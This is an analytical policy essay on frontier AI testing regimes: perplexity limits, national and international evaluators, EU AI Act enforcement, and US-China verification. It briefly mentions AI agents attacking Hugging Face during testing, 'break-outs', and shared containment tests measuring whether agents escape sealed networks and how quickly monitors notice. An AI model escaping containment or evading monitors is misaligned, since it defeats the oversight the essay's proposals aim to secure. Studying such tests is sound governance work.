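In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a stricter promise. Developers would commit not to cross certain capability limits until they could better understand and monitor their models, though he didn't say where the first limit should be (Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*). Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

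A company that stops alone loses ground and can't tell whether its rivals are being as careful, which is a good argument for a common limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September. A shared arena could at least show a company how careful its rivals are being.

OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of p₁, then p₂, and so on for N tokens,

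perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/16 would have a perplexity of 16, as if it were guessing among 16 equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and needs no judge, but companies can't directly compare their figures because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability. One splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into 1,250 tokens, so its perplexity is 16^(1,000/1,250) ≈ 9.2, which looks much better. An arena could solve this by testing every model on the same hidden texts and dividing the log of each text's probability by the number of characters instead of tokens.

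Pachocki admits that perplexity misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step, a problem that an arena couldn't solve so easily. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still produce a much more capable hacking agent by giving the same model more time and better tools.

Developers normally want high scores, but a limit would also give a company near it a reason to make its model seem worse at prediction than it is. The company could do this by reporting less precise probabilities through its online service. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published figures come from internal code that outsiders can't check. Testers would therefore need access to the model itself, not just the online service or the company's figures.

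### Compulsory tests, with and without a veto

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory safety rules that depend on a model's capabilities and apply to only a handful of laboratories. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government is well placed to help because it has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no company can match.

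OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, but CAISI's role would be to "recommend mitigations — not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

Compulsory testing would be useful even without the power to block a release. A national law could require a developer to hand over a stated version of its model by a stated date, which an arena can't do by itself. CAISI could then share the results with the Network's other members, and buyers, insurers and courts could use whatever it published. No global regulator would be involved. The public would still have no protection against a company that released a model despite a terrible result.

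*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed private testers would run the tests, which would cover models that a company trains or uses only internally. The government could block the training or use of a model if its abilities had passed a threshold without matching safeguards.

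Amodei supports the White House Accord but thinks that one company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public. He wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic's own conduct shows that voluntary steps tend to be more limited, since it plans to try a wait of 14 days. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which is a bigger sacrifice.

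Some politicians think even this law would be too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories also want mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and they ask UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes agreed thresholds.

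Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission among the supporters. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India are not among them. Only five of the Network's ten members appear on the Finnish list.

The wording is also softer than the headlines suggested. The signatories ask companies, not legislators, to adopt mandatory testing, so it isn't clear who would compel a company that declined. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the signatories did not create an agency or define a threshold.

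| Proposal | Who belongs | Who tests | Who pays | Who sees the results | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's international standards | Countries that adopt them | National institutes and other assessors | Not settled | Depends on national rules | Each government decides |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | An examiner that each company picks | The company | A committee of its board | The company decides |
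| Altman's forum | Governments, experts and companies | The forum's experts | Not settled | Not settled | Possible loss of access to the technology |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint | Leading developers in the US | CAISI | Taxpayers | CAISI and policymakers | CAISI recommends fixes |
| The leaders' call | Potentially all UN members | Independent evaluators | Not settled | States share reports of serious incidents | A new body could convene states |
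| Amodei's federal law | Leading developers in the US | Agencies or licensed testers | Not settled | At least the government | The government can block the model |

Few of these proposals settle who pays for testing, even though testers that depend on developers' fees, as the Common Criteria laboratories do, have a reason to be lenient.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Several politicians, executives and academics have suggested an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 and is part of the UN system. A country that accepts the agency's full safeguards declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors then visit to measure it, install seals and cameras, and check whether any material is missing. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its obligations, it reports the country to the UN Security Council.

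The IAEA has a treaty right to enter sites and take measurements, but it can't fine anyone or close a plant, and it leaves punishment to other bodies. That makes it less like a world regulator than its admirers and critics often assume, and more like an arena with inspectors that members have promised to let in.

Nuclear inspectors, however, can measure a physical material. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so it can design its inspections to detect the loss of that much. Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, since training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips from a few manufacturers. States could register large data centres and check how they are used. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so the models that fall under a fixed limit would become more capable each year.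 The amount of computing also doesn't show how a model behaves, so inspectors would still need tests like the Network's.

Under a 2023 design by Robert Trager and colleagues, an international organisation would certify countries whose own regulators met a common standard, rather than inspect companies directly. Member states would refuse certain trade in AI products and chips with uncertified countries. International aviation works a little like this, with national authorities overseeing airlines and the UN's aviation agency auditing those authorities. An arena could supply the test methods, but the scheme would depend on trade law and on large economies agreeing to restrict trade with countries that failed to meet the standard.

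The case for a global regulator is that national schemes apply only within a country's borders, but harm from a stolen or downloadable model can reach any country. Most of the profit, meanwhile, goes to the country that hosts the developer. If one major government opts out of strict rules, its companies gain an advantage and other governments come under pressure to relax their own rules. An arena can report this but can't stop it. People in countries with no frontier developer have the most to gain from a regulator, because they bear the risk and their own laws don't reach the developers.

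But the United States and China, the two governments that would matter most, show no sign of agreeing. Each would have to give foreign inspectors access to technology it considers vital to its economy and armed forces. President Trump has argued for lighter rules even at home, citing the danger of China catching up. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reports that more than 200 experts and public figures called in 2025 for binding international "red lines" by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, governments have issued statements and held talks but have set no binding limits.

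Political limits can change, as they did for atomic energy. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of it, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. The IAEA was founded eleven years later with a much narrower role, and most countries accepted full safeguards only under the non-proliferation treaty of 1968. Even then, Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors, who discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. A global regulator for AI may become possible, but a plan for the next two or three years can't depend on it.

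The UN has begun with discussion. All its members held their first meeting devoted to AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

### Do voluntary standards hold off the law?

Critics have good reason to suspect that developers propose voluntary standards to avoid compulsory ones. A voluntary standard gives legislators an excuse to wait, and the industry decides what is in it. European carmakers' 2002 agreement on pedestrian safety, for example, left out the best available tests. OpenAI's blueprint also asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks, so a mild federal law could remove stronger state laws. State legislators may resist. The sponsors of three state frontier AI safety laws called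 the summer's break-outs a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Developers can reply that somebody has to work out the tests before a law can require them. If a law had already attached a penalty to the maths scores in the Network's pilot, the penalty would have depended partly on how each team's program read the answers.

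OpenAI's record also doesn't fit the simplest version of the accusation. Lehane writes that voluntary standards should complement compulsory ones, and OpenAI has supported safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. In September it endorsed four more Californian bills, including some it had previously declined to support. Amodei is asking for a law that could block his own company's models, and he opposes a broad override of state laws, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But these are public positions, which carry little risk until a particular bill comes to a vote.

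A legislature could make testing compulsory from a fixed date and let the voluntary bodies work out the methods until then. It would not have to guess whether developers sincerely want good standards or are playing for time. Either way, they would have until that date to produce the standards and could not delay testing beyond it.

### Evidence for authorities that already exist

A middle course between voluntary testing and a global regulator is for an arena to supply evidence and existing authorities to act on it. Of these authorities, the European Union has the most power to act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

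Suppose the Network's British member finds that a model sold in Europe gives real help with cyberattacks. Under the Act, a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission if it suspects a concrete risk to the EU, and nothing prevents it from relying on a foreign test. The Commission can demand documents from the developer. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it, with access to the model through an online interface or to its source code. If this evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can order the developer to add safeguards, and it can restrict or recall the model. It can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

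A foreign result can therefore start the process but not finish it. The developer has a right to answer the accusations, so the Commission would want the full logs as well as the score. The Commission belongs to the Network, which should make the logs easier to get.

For high-risk products, the Act allows testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU to do the work of European testing bodies. Countries have no equivalent certificate to exchange for frontier models, because developers assess their own models and the Commission checks them. This may be for the best, because if the Commission had to accept every model that passed a foreign evaluation, developers would look for the most lenient evaluator, as they can under the Common Criteria. It is safer to allow any competent institute to warn that a model is dangerous, but not to approve models on the EU's behalf.

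In the invented example from the first section, the Commission would retest only the 125 models out of 1,000 that failed the foreign test. It would avoid 875 retests but miss any unsafe models that had passed.

| | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 900 |
| Fail the foreign test | 80 | 45 |
| Also fail an equally good European test | 64 | About 2 |

If the two tests make independent errors, the second almost eliminates false accusations, but it also lets through an additional 16 dangerous models. The Commission could reduce that number by repeating a test whenever the two results disagree. It should also test some of the models that passed abroad, since 20 of those 875 models are dangerous.

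Foreign test results could also be useful in Illinois under SB 315, the state's law on independent audits of frontier developers. An auditor mainly checks whether a company did what its safety plan promised. If the plan says that expert-level hacking ability triggers stronger security, a foreign institute's test can show that the model had reached that level, and the auditor can then check whether the company strengthened its security. The institute couldn't do the audit itself unless it met the state's requirements for auditors and saw the company's internal documents, which an arena normally doesn't see.

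Product laws also leave a gap before release. The European rules apply mainly once a company puts a model on the market, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Amodei's proposal covers that period. An arena could help by reporting incidents in its members' tests to every authority that might have jurisdiction, though Lee and Hedlin find no US federal law that specifically requires developers to report such incidents.

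### The United States and China

Of the two leading AI powers, the United States has a specialised testing centre, CAISI, with little money and no power to compel anyone. China has ample power over its companies but no central body for testing AI safety. Lee and Hedlin describe authority there as split between the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and others. Many of China's best technical experts work at research institutes that can't demand access to a company's models, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The government has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models.

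China's equivalent of the foreign AI institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of existing research bodies that deals with foreign counterparts. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. The association gives the Network a contact in China, but it can't order a Chinese company to take a test.

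The governments' own talks have advanced slowly. After the presidents met in Beijing in May, China announced an AI dialogue, but Washington at first issued no matching statement (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). In September, American officials proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) stresses that neither includes enforcement or verification, and compares them to the voluntary measures the Cold War powers used to avoid misunderstandings.

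By mid-November the channel still wasn't working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use that month's summit in Shenzhen to discuss how to warn each other and how to share ways of testing advanced systems. Days earlier, the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting their AI supply chains, and China had objected to closed groupings.

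Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact doesn't need trust if it has agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, that verification gives each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments.

Suppose two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. In this invented example, each gets a payoff of 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3, because an accident would hurt it too, and the other gets 0. A country that thinks the other will show restraint with probability p expects 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better if p is above 2/3. Shared test results that raised its confidence in the other's restraint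 from 50% to 80% would change its choice from racing to restraint.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, because the winner expects a lasting advantage. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does, so extra confidence makes no difference. Catching cheating in time can help. If each country promises to race as soon as it catches the other racing, and catches a cheater with probability d, cheating is worth 5(1 − d) + 2d on average. That is less than 4 only if d is above 1/3.

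An arena is poorly suited to this second case because it tests only the models that members bring to it. Finding a model that a government or company is training in secret would take intelligence work or some way of checking data centres.

Governments could still share tests in steps that reveal little. They could begin by exchanging methods, and each could run the same tests on its own country's models. Before they exchange results, each could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its results file, a short code that changes completely if anybody alters the file. This would stop either side from adjusting its figures after seeing the other's. The file would also need to contain a long random number. Otherwise, if the result were the number of successes in ten attempts, the other side could compute the fingerprints of all eleven possible answers and see which one matched. Even with these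 steps, a government could still falsify its results before publishing the fingerprint.

To catch that, each side would have to test the other's models. American institutes can already test many Chinese models because the developers publish the weights. Chinese institutes have no such access to closed American models, so the United States would have to offer more than China, and it may see no reason to. Even friendlier rivals find it hard to arrange such tests. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close in 2026 to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models but didn't complete the agreement.

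The choice of what to test matters as much as the procedure. A detailed test of hacking or weapons skills would show a rival what to aim for, and a list of successful jailbreaks would show it how to attack. Tests of containment carry less risk. Both governments want to know whether an agent can escape a sealed network and how quickly a monitor would notice. They could share a standard practice network with a few deliberate leaks, and each could run its own agents there without telling the other how capable those agents were.
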